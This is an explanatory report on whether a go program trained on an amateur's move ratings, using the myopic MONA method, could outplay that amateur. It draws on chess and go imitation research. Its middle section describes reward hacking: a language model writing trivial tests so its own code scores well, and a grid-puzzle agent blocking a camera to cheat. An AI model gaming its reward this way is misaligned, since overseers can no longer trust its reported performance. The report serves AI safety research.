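# Can a game-playing policy trained on human judgement become better than the humans who judge it?

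## The question and the training method behind it

Programs that play board games such as chess and go mostly learn from results. They play many games, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. The strongest of these programs overtook the best human players years ago. A program can also learn from human judgement. People, or a model of how people judge, rate each move as it is played, and training makes highly rated moves more likely regardless of who wins. The program then learns only what its raters believe about how to win. The question is whether it can still play better than they do, by how much, and whether it can find good moves that none of them would have chosen.

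The question has practical importance for AI safety researchers. In 2025 a group at Google DeepMind published MONA, a training method that deliberately limits a system to what an overseer can foresee, and acknowledged that this may make the system less capable. Go is a convenient game for measuring any loss of ability because the winner is undisputed.

### Policies, value functions and evaluators

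In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The player to move typically has about 250 legal moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduces AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at the full-sized game without a handicap. The paper also examines a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, with AlphaGo to move as Black.

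One of AlphaGo's neural networks takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. It learned these probabilities from 30 million positions on KGS, an online go server, and predicted the human's move in new positions 57% of the time. This network is a *policy*, a rule for choosing a move in a given position. Another network takes a position and outputs a single number that estimates who will win. AlphaGo ran it on every position Black could reach in one move to get a winning percentage for each move. This second network is a *value function*, which assigns a number to each position. The simplest way to play using a value function is the *greedy policy*, which chooses the move that leads to the position with the highest number. AlphaGo itself searched further ahead.

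A value function always assumes something about who plays the rest of the game. Silver and colleagues define the value of a position *s* under a policy *p* as

v^p(s) = E[ z | both players follow p from s onwards ]

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and E is the average over the ways the game might go. A position that a professional wins easily may be a coin toss between amateurs. An amateur's value function and a professional's can therefore give it different numbers, and both can be right about the games they describe. There is also a value function for perfect play, written v*, but nobody can compute it for go.

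In a game against AlphaGo, Fan Hui did not play the reply that the program had predicted, but when he commented on the game afterwards, he preferred the predicted move to his own. If someone trained a program on judgements like this, Fan Hui would be its *evaluator*, the person, group or model whose ratings of moves or positions serve as the training signal. One example proves little, but it illustrates the gap between finding a good move during a game and recognising one. Most of the hope that a program can become better than its evaluator rests on this gap.

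### How strong is a 5-dan amateur?

The evaluator in the experiment that prompted this question is a 5-dan amateur go player. Beginners start in the kyu grades and then move up to the amateur dan grades. The Irish Go Association's *Ranking System* compares these amateur dan grades to black belts and counts them from 1 to 9. Professionals have a separate dan ranking, also from 1 to 9, so a 5-dan amateur is not equivalent to a 5-dan professional. Players can enter the professional ranking only through official qualifying tournaments in Japan, Korea, China or Europe.

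Elo ratings give a finer measure. They turn the difference D between two players' ratings into an expected score for the stronger one, which in a game without draws is simply the chance of winning:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 76 games in 100, while equally rated players each win about 50. Silver and colleagues put one amateur dan rank on KGS at roughly 230 points, or 79 wins in 100.

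The European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system* describes European go ratings as derived from Elo but with their own scale factor, so a European point is not an Elo point. An older description in the same database sets an average 1-dan amateur at 2100 and adds 100 points per grade, which puts a 5-dan at 2500. It provisionally starts professionals at 2700 and places the top professional grade at 2940. In the European Go Federation's 2026 list, the professionals in third to tenth place have ratings between 2661 and 2753.

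Our amateur is about two grades below an ordinary European professional and four or more below the top of the scale. If a grade is worth 230 Elo points here too, the amateur would win about one game in fifteen against the European professional. The 230-point figure comes from an online server and we are applying it to tournament ranks, so the estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. It still shows that a program could become much stronger than this evaluator and lose to professionals.

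### Ordinary reinforcement learning and myopic training

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards actions that bring more of them. In the ordinary version, rewards that come later also strengthen the earlier actions that led to them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write the target for an action a in state s as

choose a to maximize r(s, a) + E[ sum of later rewards ]

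where a discount factor may shrink rewards that lie further off. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning used a reward of zero for every move until the game ended, and then +1 or −1. Whatever push the fortieth move received came from a result many moves later.

*Myopic training* deletes the second term. It strengthens each action only by the reward for that action. Applied to go with the ordinary reward, this would be hopeless, since every move before the last earns zero. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, fills the gap with a forecast:

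choose a to maximize r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. In go, the immediate reward is zero until the game ends, so for almost the whole game a program trained with MONA learns to play whichever move the evaluator rates highest.

The difference is where the foresight comes from. In *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight through optimization, in which training works backwards from what actually happened, from foresight through reward, in which the person giving the reward has already thought about the future. MONA keeps only foresight through reward. The person giving approval may therefore use long study, the agent's own explanation of its move or even a prediction market, but must not use what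 the action turned out to cause.

MONA is designed to stop *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A rater scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, because easy tests led to a high score for the code. The resulting code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. Under MONA, with the same ratings, the score for the code did not reinforce the choice of easy tests. The model scored lower than it had under ordinary reinforcement learning but wrote better code.

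In a June 2025 interview for the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner of the MONA team why a trivial but correct test would score worse than a thorough one, even when only the immediate reward counts. Lindner answered that the rater, itself a language model, probably favoured thorough tests a little despite its instructions, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. I think this limits the result but doesn't invalidate it. Cutting the link to later rewards removed the incentive to cheat, but what the model learned to do instead depended on the rater's preferences.

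A second experiment used Camera Dropbox, a small grid puzzle in which the program should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The approval in that experiment came from an exact calculation. When Heath replaced it with approval that a model had learned from examples, the best run still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the low figure to the short training. The drop is therefore weak evidence about learned approval. The exact-calculation result does not carry over to go either, because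 a go evaluator would have to be learned.

### Why accept weaker play

Farquhar and colleagues picture a spotlight on the strategies that human experts can understand. Other work on oversight tries to widen the spotlight, while MONA leaves it as it is and removes the incentive to step outside it. Training gives no extra reward for a plan whose merits the overseer cannot understand, so the system has no incentive to learn one, even if the overseer would never have noticed anything wrong.

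The method also rules out good plans that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this loss and consider it worthwhile for sufficiently superhuman systems, where nobody could tell an incomprehensible good plan from an incomprehensible bad one. They do not recommend accepting it with today's systems. They also do not think the method confines a system to human habits. The system might work faster than people can, or come up with something new and explain to them why it would work.

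Lindner told Filan that MONA would probably not match the best that training on outcomes could achieve, but that it could get well past human level, because people are far better at evaluating ideas than at inventing them. His example was supervising students, whose research proposals he can often see are excellent though he would not have thought of them. The paper also has a theorem that, under idealised conditions, MONA does at least as well as the expert who gives the approval. Lindner's argument rests on his experience of research, and an experiment in go could test it. The experiment could not test MONA's safety benefit, because winning is a perfectly specified goal and leaves no hidden misbehaviour for the overseer to miss. It would measure only how much performance is lost by training on approval instead of outcomes.

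### The proposed experiment

Filan proposed training something like AlphaGo, with a model about as good as a 5-dan amateur as the overseer. "Use that player's value function for the approval," he suggested, and see how much better than the amateur, if at all, the trained program becomes. He found the trade-off hard to reason about in the abstract and wanted more examples. The experiment would not need a human amateur, since an online go program of the right strength would do. Lindner called it a great experiment and pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist. Filan thought an enterprising graduate student with enough computing power could manage it.

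Two variants came up in the same conversation. The value function could be that of a top professional, who might see merit in moves that an amateur would dismiss. Or, as Lindner suggested, a team of experts could carefully debate whether a move was good. Filan expected the debate to be hard to run and suggested an easier substitute, in which the 5-dan amateur uses some look-ahead to see a few continuations before rating a move.

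Letting the evaluator look ahead changes the kind of approval being given. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the cautious end, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In go, that means asking "would I win from here?", and an amateur will answer no for some positions that a stronger player would win. A slightly looser version asks how useful the action is if the agent carries on, so the amateur has to guess at play above their own level. Further along, the overseer plays out the rest in a simulator. At the far end, the agent plays to the finish and the overseer reads off the result, which makes MONA ordinary reinforcement learning again. Anyone who runs the go experiment has to set how much of the game is played out for the evaluator, because with enough of it the program will surpass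 the amateur for the uninteresting reason that it is learning from results again.

### What counts as exceeding the evaluator

A policy can exceed its evaluator in two senses. It can play better than the evaluator, as measured in Elo points from games, or it can play moves that the evaluator would not endorse. Either can happen without the other. Suppose an amateur can usually recognize the best move when someone points to it, but overlooks it in one position out of ten during a real game. A program that always plays the amateur's top-rated move would avoid those oversights and beat the amateur, even though the amateur would endorse every move. A program that plays at random loses while making moves that no evaluator would endorse.

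Training on approval aims to improve a program's play only in ways the evaluator endorses. But a model of the evaluator can have errors, so the program may learn moves that the model rates highly and the person would not.

In this report, "better" means winning more games. A superhuman program is stronger than the best human players, which is a much lower standard than perfect play, where a program makes an optimal move from every legal position. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained a program modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, to play Connect Four, a game with an exact solver. In 60 games against itself, the program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves but made at least one mistake in every game.

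That leaves the moves no expert would choose. Some are simply bad. The good ones, as later results or much stronger programs reveal them, fall into three classes according to what it takes to convince the expert:

- Moves recognised on sight: the expert would not have come up with the move, but sees that it is good once it is on the board, perhaps after a little thought.
- Moves recognised after play-out or argument: the expert rejects the move at first, then accepts it when someone plays the position forward or makes the case for it.
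- Moves still judged bad: the expert has seen the continuations and heard the case, and remains unconvinced.

Filan described how people come to accept a move as good after seeing how play continues. Go programs have overturned much of what players believed about openings. An expert looks at one of the new opening moves and sees an obvious way to punish it, but the program answers with a move the expert had not considered. After this happens two more times, the punishment looks less effective and the opening move looks better. Filan estimated that about ten moves of look-ahead are often enough, in a game of around 200. This estimate is an impression from following computer go closely, not a count.

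A program trained on plain approval can learn the moves that its evaluator recognises as good on sight. If a move's merit becomes clear only through a play-out or an argument, the program can learn it only if the evaluator gets one before giving the rating. If the evaluator still judges a good move bad after that, the program can learn it only through luck or error, and Lindner conceded that some exceptionally good go moves would be out of reach. The number of such moves, and how much strength a program loses without them, depend on who is judging. Filan guessed, for instance, that a 5-dan amateur's value function would rate AlphaGo's Move 37 low, while a top professional's might not.

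## How human judgement becomes a value function

Nobody can copy a value function directly from an amateur's mind, so anyone who runs Filan's experiment has to fit one by adjusting a neural network until its outputs match some record of what people have done or said. The record can be who won the games, which moves people chose, or how people rated moves when asked. Fitting to each of these records gives a different evaluator, even when the same amateurs supplied them all.

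### Fitting to the results of games

Online servers store millions of games with their results. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) used games from the chess server Lichess to train Maia, a family of nine networks. Each network learned from 12 million games to imitate players in one narrow band of ratings between 1100 and 1900. Each serves as both a policy and a value function, through two outputs called the policy head and the value head.

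Training adjusts the value head to make the squared error as small as possible:

loss = (v(s) − z)²

where v(s) is the network's number for position s and z is the result of the game that passed through it. Suppose 100 games between 1500-rated players reach the same position, and the player to move wins 60, draws 10 and loses 30. If a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the number with the smallest total error is the average result, 0.30. Most positions occur only once, so the network has to estimate this average from similar positions. What it learns is the value of the position when 1500-rated players finish the game.

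Learning a value function from human games is hard because all the positions in one game share a single result. When Silver and colleagues first tried it on human go games for AlphaGo, the network memorized how particular games had ended and judged new positions poorly. In *Maia-2*, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained one network to cover all ratings and checked its value head for calibration, meaning that players should go on to win about 70% of the positions it rates at 70%. Calibration is a modest test, because a network that rated every position at 50% would pass it but be useless for choosing moves.

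Even a perfect fit answers only one question, which is what happens if these people play on. Imagine an amateur with two candidate moves. The solid one wins 60% of games between amateurs. The other sets a trap. Seven opponents in ten fall into it, and the amateur then wins 90% of the time. The other three find the refutation, and the amateur then wins 30%. The trap's value is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

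so a value function fitted to amateur results prefers it. Against a professional, who would always find the refutation, the trap wins 30% of the time at best.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, compared chess moves chosen for human results with moves chosen for sound play. They trained a human value function, a network that predicts how well players of a given rating will do from a position, on 256 million positions from Lichess. In each test position, they compared the move this network predicted would give humans of that rating the best results with the move chosen by Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, which assumes excellent play from then on. Simulated humans then finished the game 64 times. The network's move did over 2% better than Stockfish's for players rated 800 and about 0.3% better for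 players rated 2400.

In those simulations the same network chose the moves and simulated the human players, which biases the results towards its own choices. The researchers therefore also ran 600 games with 20 real players, who took over after one of the two moves had been played. Players rated below 2000 again did significantly better after the human-value move, by more than 35% in the weakest group. The strongest group did equally well with both. The researchers had picked positions where they predicted a difference of at least 20%, so these gaps are much larger than a typical position would show. But the direction of the effect is convincing evidence that, for weak and middling players, the best practical move is sometimes not the soundest one.

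The advantage shrinks as the human makes fewer of the moves. In simulated games by 800-rated players, the human value function still gave better help than Stockfish when it supplied up to half of their moves. For 2400-rated players, the limit was about one move in twenty. Beyond that, the function's estimates, which assume human play, no longer fit the games being played. A program that chooses all its own moves has the same problem, because its evaluator predicts how an amateur would finish the game and the program will play differently.

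### Fitting to what people choose

The moves that experts choose also record their judgement. Galperin (1994) notes in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* that Gerald Tesauro first trained a backgammon evaluation function on human experts' rankings of moves, before he turned to self-play. Tesauro called the method comparison training and used it in his program Neurogammon. The shogi program Bonanza later learned from expert games in a similar way.

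For every recorded decision, the network scores the position after the expert's move and the positions after the alternatives. Training pushes the first score above the others. A common loss for each pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(−(V(chosen) − V(other))))

If the chosen position scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training corrects the network strongly. Training produces a score for each position, but the score is not a winning percentage, since adding 10 to every score would change no comparison and no loss. These scores are enough for a greedy policy, which only needs to compare positions.

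Maia's policy head learns from the same kind of record but outputs the probability that a person will play each move. It does not assign a value to the resulting positions.

Choices are a flawed guide to judgement because people can only choose moves they have thought of. After playing AlphaGo, Fan Hui said that the reply it had predicted was better than the one he played. Comparison training would have recorded the opposite preference. An evaluator fitted to choices therefore penalizes moves that an expert would recognize as good but fail to find.

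### Fitting to what people say when asked

The remaining approach is to show people moves and ask them to judge each one. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built a system called TAMER that did this in 2009. A human trainer watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict the signal for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers already consider an action's later consequences when judging it, which makes TAMER an early example of myopic training on approval. A later version, Deep TAMER, used deep neural networks.

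People find it hard to use a numerical scale consistently. An 8 in the morning may be a 7 after lunch. It is easier to ask which of two moves is better, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the answers into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Here R_A and R_B are the scores of the two moves. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.69, so 69 judges in 100 should prefer A. Fitting works in reverse, so if 69 judges in 100 prefer A, the network learns to score A about 0.8 above B. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with moves in place of players and preferences in place of wins. A gap of 0.8 corresponds to 139 Elo points.

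The formula estimates how much better a move is from how often people disagree about it, which can be misleading. If everybody sees that A gains a single point of territory over B, the fitted gap will be large, although the point may hardly affect the result. The gap will be close to zero when a move wins the game but half the judges don't see why. Networks fitted to preferences also have errors of their own, which a program can learn to exploit if it trains against them for long enough.

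Human ratings are also slow to collect. An amateur who rated a move every ten seconds for eight hours would produce 2,880 ratings a day, while each Maia network learned from 12 million games. This makes a stand-in for the amateur attractive, but somebody has to decide which of the amateur's qualities it should copy.

### Which of these is the amateur's value function?

Filan's phrase "that player's value function" could mean either a prediction of results or a model of the player's beliefs. Suppose amateurs think an opening move is bad, but it wins 54% of the time when one of them plays it. A value function fitted to results would rate the move highly, while one fitted to the amateurs' choices or ratings would rate it poorly. The 54% may overstate how well the move would work for amateurs in general, because the few who try an unpopular move may be the ones who have studied it.

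MONA's rules allow either version, because the results of old games between other people are not consequences of the program's own moves. But game results contain lessons that no individual amateur has learned, so a program trained on them might surpass the amateur partly by learning from other people's experience. Testing Lindner's claim that people evaluate better than they invent therefore requires an evaluator fitted to what the amateur says about a move after seeing it.

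### Why the model can judge better than the person

However it is fitted, an evaluator may be more accurate than the people behind it. Suppose 25 judges estimate a player's chance of winning from some position. Each makes an independent error with a typical size of 0.10. They also share a bias: all of them overrate the position by 0.05. Averaging shrinks the independent part by the square root of the number of judges:

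0.10 / √25 = 0.02

The bias stays at 0.05. The typical total error falls from 0.11 for one judge to 0.054 for the average. Averaging a hundred judges would only reduce it to 0.051.

Suppose the judges now compare two moves, one of which is truly better by 0.05. With normally distributed errors and no shared bias, a single judge picks the better move 64% of the time, and the average of 25 judges picks it 96% of the time. If all the judges share a bias of 0.08 in favour of the worse move, a single judge still picks the better one 42% of the time, because random error sometimes outweighs the bias, but the average picks it only 14% of the time. Averaging reduces individual errors but not the shared bias, so it more reliably selects the move the judges collectively favour, even when that move is worse. A bias that raised both moves equally would cancel out in the comparison.

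Galperin faced the same issue in backgammon. His method chose moves by playing many games to the end with a learned value function. His argument that this would help assumed that the function's errors were random noise. He called that assumption naive because the function might systematically overlook an important strategy, but all his results showed an improvement.

A model can also remove noise from a single person's judgement, which matters more for an experiment with one amateur. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple weighted sum of the test scores to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The resulting formula was usually more accurate than the clinician. It applied the clinician's general approach consistently from case to case. In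 a 2016 meta-analysis, Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges overall, and found no clear evidence that this depended on whether the judge was a novice or an expert.

The same may well not hold in go. A weighted sum suits a diagnosis in which each test score counts for or against an answer, but the value of a go position can depend on a single stone. A network flexible enough to represent that can also reproduce a judge's individual mistakes, especially if it is trained on few ratings.

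### Imitators that outplay the players they copy

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test, using networks trained to continue the written records of human chess games from Lichess. The networks saw only the moves and results as text, without the board or the players' ratings. Three networks learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The team then measured each network's rating in 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced strengths.

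The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how a program chooses among moves. At temperature 1 it plays each move with the probability it has assigned to that move, while near 0 it almost always plays the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

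Zhang and colleagues proved why temperature matters, under the simplifying assumption that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. At temperature 1, the network reproduces the players' moves in their original proportions, so its expected score is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best player's. Near temperature 0, it plays the most probable move, which amounts to taking a majority vote. Suppose that each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise blunders, with the blunders scattered over many moves. The network then plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, but every time near 0. But if 45% of the players make the same natural-looking blunder, that blunder becomes the most probable move, and the low-temperature network always plays it.

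Low temperature helped most in a minority of positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

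Success therefore requires the players' errors to be diverse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from only three datasets and includes hardly any middlegame positions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues put the average Lichess rating at 1525, so the improvement stopped at about the level of an average player.

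The Maia chess networks show a similar pattern. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest Maia networks, at low temperature, appear to outperform the players they imitate. The strongest is hundreds of Elo points weaker than its players, except in very fast games. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that chooses moves without search copies only their intuition. In very fast games, the humans have to rely on intuition too. The paper reports the same limit in go, where programs that purely imitated top players had not risen above the middle expert ranks on online servers. A 5-dan amateur is a strong player who reads ahead, so a network that simply imitates one may well be weaker.

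Zhang and colleagues state that their result shows only the removal of errors, and offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. A majority vote can produce a program stronger than every voter, but the move that wins the vote is one that many voters already play.

Later researchers looked for other ways a model can surpass the group it learns from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the majority-vote effect *skill denoising* and describe two other effects. In *skill selection*, the model follows whichever expert knows the subject. In *skill generalization*, it combines facts that are split among different experts. They tested these ideas with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and filled the gaps with random errors, a language model trained on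 their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 votes were enough for the right answer to win because the wrong votes were spread over many answers.

Real non-experts tend to have the same misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and a majority vote then fails. Skill selection can still work if people say more about what they know than about what they don't. In go, that might mean giving more weight to endgame ratings from players who study endgames. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess version, in which a language model switches between networks that each learned from one grandmaster's games. Switching gave stronger play than averaging the networks. The opponent was Stockfish, at levels as low as 0, and beating it at that level doesn't show whether the combination plays better than the grandmasters.

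### A ready-made model of human go players

The go experiment may not need a new network. In July 2024, the open-source go program KataGo gained an extra network trained on a large number of human games, which predicts how players of a chosen rank would move. In one position its developers use as an example, the network set to 20 kyu, close to beginner level, predicts that Black will simply follow White's last move. At 1 dan, it predicts moves that show a sense of good local shape. At 9 dan, its top prediction is a precise strike at a weak point, which stronger analysis confirms is one of the best moves. The announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* adds that the network can imitate professionals from different years, back to 1800, and KataGo's *Extra Networks* page also lists handicap games.

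The developers compare the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", and warn that the predictions are less accurate for high dan players, who do read ahead. A later KataGo release has a setting that plays in a partly human style at a strength the developers call "possibly mildly-superhuman". That setting adds search and runs KataGo's ordinary network alongside the one that imitates humans, so its strength isn't evidence of how well imitation alone can play.

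The network's developers describe it as a predictor of moves and don't report how well it predicts the winner at each rank. To get a 5-dan value function from it, one would first have to compare its winning percentages with the results of real 5-dan games, as Tang and colleagues did for Maia-2 in chess. Alternatively, one could have the network play both sides at the 5-dan setting and count the wins. With 64 games from a position, the estimate would typically be off by about 6 percentage points. Comparing all 250 or so legal moves on one turn would take about 16,000 games, and the estimates would be for 5-dan players who never read ahead.

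Using one network for every rank also carries a risk. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside Maia-2 when it imitates weak players. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. Retraining only the network's last layer then raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The test used only positions that Maia-2 already solves at high rating settings, so the figure doesn't measure its general strength. But it shows that the network still contains information needed for stronger moves when it plays like a beginner.

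A network that has learned from 9-dan games can still stand in for an amateur as an evaluator, because a program in training receives only the network's ratings, and those can still be faithful to the amateur's judgement. But if the experimenter also starts the program from a copy of the network, the program could become stronger than 5 dan by using what the network learned from 9-dan games, and nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the amateur's judgement. Narayanan and colleagues' chess network also retains knowledge from earlier training, since they started from Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, before training it on human games.

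## One step of improvement over the evaluator's own play

A program that copies an amateur perfectly plays as well as the amateur, but a greedy policy that uses the amateur's value function can play better. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such a policy never plays worse than the player whose value function it uses, provided that the values are exactly right. They call imitation a "0-step" improvement over that player and their own method a 1-step improvement. The proof relies on assumptions that a real go experiment would break.

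### Why the greedy policy does at least as well as the expert

Call the expert's policy π. Let v_π(s) be the expert's chance of winning from position s, and let Q_π(s, a) be the chance of winning if the program plays move a and the expert then takes over. The approval in the theorem is the value of the position that a move leads to. In go, where no reward arrives before the end of the game, training on this approval therefore produces the policy

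π_MONA(s) = the move a with the highest Q_π(s, a)

In Theorem B.4, Farquhar and colleagues prove that this policy's chance of winning is at least v_π(s) from every position s. They derive this from the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. For a board game, the argument has three steps.

1. Replace one of the expert's moves. An expert may play different moves in the same position on different days, so v_π(s) is an average of the values of those moves, weighted by how often the expert plays each one. An average can't be higher than the highest value available. If the program plays the highest-valued move and the expert finishes the game, the chance of winning is therefore at least v_π(s).
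2. Replace the next move too. Whatever the opponent replies, the program faces a new position in which the same reasoning applies. Two greedy moves followed by the expert are at least as good as one greedy move followed by the expert.
3. Carry on to the end of the game. Each replacement raises the chance of winning or leaves it unchanged. Eventually the expert has no moves left to make, and the program has played the whole game.

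The same steps give the size of the improvement. Each replacement adds the difference between the best move's value and the expert's average in that position, so the total gain is

V_greedy − V_π = average over the program's games of the sum of [ max Q_π(s, a) − v_π(s) ]

The sum runs over the positions in which the program has to move, and it is zero only if the expert already plays a highest-valued move in all of them. Narayanan and colleagues base their chess study on the related fact that only an optimal player's moves always agree with that player's own value function. Any imperfect player therefore has positions in which their own true value function favours a better move than the one they usually play.

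### A position with three moves

Suppose that many experts have reached the same position and chosen among three moves.

| Move | Share of experts who play it | Chance of winning if an expert plays on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 0.52 |
| B | 29% | 0.50 |
| C | 1% | 0.58 |

A program that copies the experts in these proportions has a chance of winning of

0.70 × 0.52 + 0.29 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.58 ≈ 0.515

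A program that always plays the most popular move, as the chess networks did at low temperature, chooses A and gets 0.52. The greedy policy chooses C, which only one expert in 100 plays, and gets 0.58 even if an expert has to finish the game. Playing the most popular move improves on plain imitation by half a percentage point here, while choosing by value improves on it by six and a half.

If the program had three opportunities like this in a typical game and otherwise matched the expert, its chance of beating an opponent of the expert's strength would rise from 50% to about 70%. That is a gain of roughly 140 Elo points, a little over half of one amateur grade on the KGS server.

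It is hard to learn that C is worth 0.58 when hardly anyone plays it. Among 10,000 recorded games from this position, only about 100 would contain C. An estimate from 100 games is typically off by 5 percentage points, nearly as much as C's six-point lead over A. With 100,000 games, the typical error would fall to 1.6 points, but few positions beyond the opening occur that often. The network therefore has to infer C's value from similar positions, and its training data has the fewest examples of the moves that experts neglect.

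A much stronger player would win 70% of games after playing a fourth move, D, but the evaluator scores it at 0.45. The greedy policy never plays D, and training a program on the evaluator's scores doesn't help, because the program always gets a lower reward for D than for C.

The low score might be wrong, or it might be a correct prediction that experts would win only 45% of the time after D because they don't know how to follow it up. In the second case the theorem still holds, since playing D and then handing the game to an expert would be a bad idea. The program might have followed D up better than the experts, but a value function that assumes expert play doesn't account for that. To account for it, someone would have to refit the value function to the program's own games.

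### When the expert plays perfectly

Theorem B.3 in the same paper covers approval based on an optimal player's value function. A program that is greedy on these values also plays optimally, because the best result a player can force from a position equals the best result available among the positions one move away. From a winning position, for example, some move always leads to another winning position, and the value function identifies it.

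In Connect Four, for example, a solver can compute the optimal value of each position. A program that looked one move ahead and picked the move with the best value would never turn a winning position into a draw or a loss, because the solver's values already account for all later play.

The theorem, which Farquhar and colleagues call an "existence proof", shows that MONA can reach optimal play in any task if the approval is good enough. Nobody can supply such approval for go. But the theorem also shows that optimizing one move at a time does not in itself weaken play, so if a fully trained program plays badly, the weakness must come from the evaluator's values.

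### True values and stated opinions

Theorem B.4 requires the expert's true chances of winning from each position. If a program uses the expert's opinion of those chances instead, the theorem's guarantee does not apply, and the program can become weaker than the expert.

Suppose an amateur who admires bold invasions gives one a 60% chance of winning, although amateurs who try it win only 40% of the time. In real games, the same amateur gets nervous and plays a safe move that wins 52% of the time. A program trained on the amateur's ratings will invade and do worse than the amateur.

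To test Lindner's claim about human judgement, the go experiment must use an evaluator fitted to what the amateur says about moves. The theorem doesn't cover that evaluator, because it applies only to one that accurately predicts the results of amateur games.

The two evaluators also differ in the room they leave for improvement. If the amateur carefully considers every legal move and always plays the one they rate highest, a program that always picks the highest-rated move will play the same moves and gain nothing. It can gain only where the amateur plays worse than they judge, because of time pressure, carelessness or overlooking a move. A program that uses accurate predictions of results can also gain where the amateur's judgement is wrong.

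### How small errors add up

No fitted value function is exact. Suppose that every move's value is within e of the truth. The best move may then be scored e too low and a worse move e too high, so the program can prefer a move that is truly worse by as much as 2e. If the program makes T moves in a game, the losses can add up to 2eT, and the guarantee weakens to

V_program ≥ V_π − 2eT

In a go game of about 200 moves, each player makes 100. If e is 0.005, or half a percentage point, then

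2 × 0.005 × 100 = 1

A chance of winning can't fall by more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. With e = 0.001, the guarantee still allows the program's win rate to fall from 50% to 30%.

An error of half a percentage point is already very small. Estimating one position's value that precisely by playing games from it would take about 10,000 games, and doing this for all 250 legal moves would take 2.5 million games per turn.

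The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors favour a worse move at every turn. Random errors cause smaller losses. If the program chose between two moves each turn, and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a typical size of 0.005, it would lose at most 0.0012 per move on average, or 0.12 over the game. The program would still beat the expert if its average gain from choosing greedily exceeded this loss. With 250 candidates the loss can be greater, because the highest score often goes to a move that the evaluator overrates.

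Farquhar and colleagues report that even noisy foresight worked well in their experiments. This is encouraging, but their tasks were two-step problems for language models and small grid puzzles, where errors have much less time to accumulate than in a game of go. The experiment has to test whether a real evaluator helps over 100 moves, because the theorem doesn't determine this at any realistic level of accuracy.

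### Beating amateurs and beating professionals

The proof also holds the opponent fixed, because its second step requires that the value of the new position is defined against the same opponent as before. A value function fitted to games between 5-dan amateurs predicts results against a 5-dan opponent, so Theorem B.4 guarantees only that the greedy program will win at least half its games against 5-dans, with no guarantee about games against professionals.

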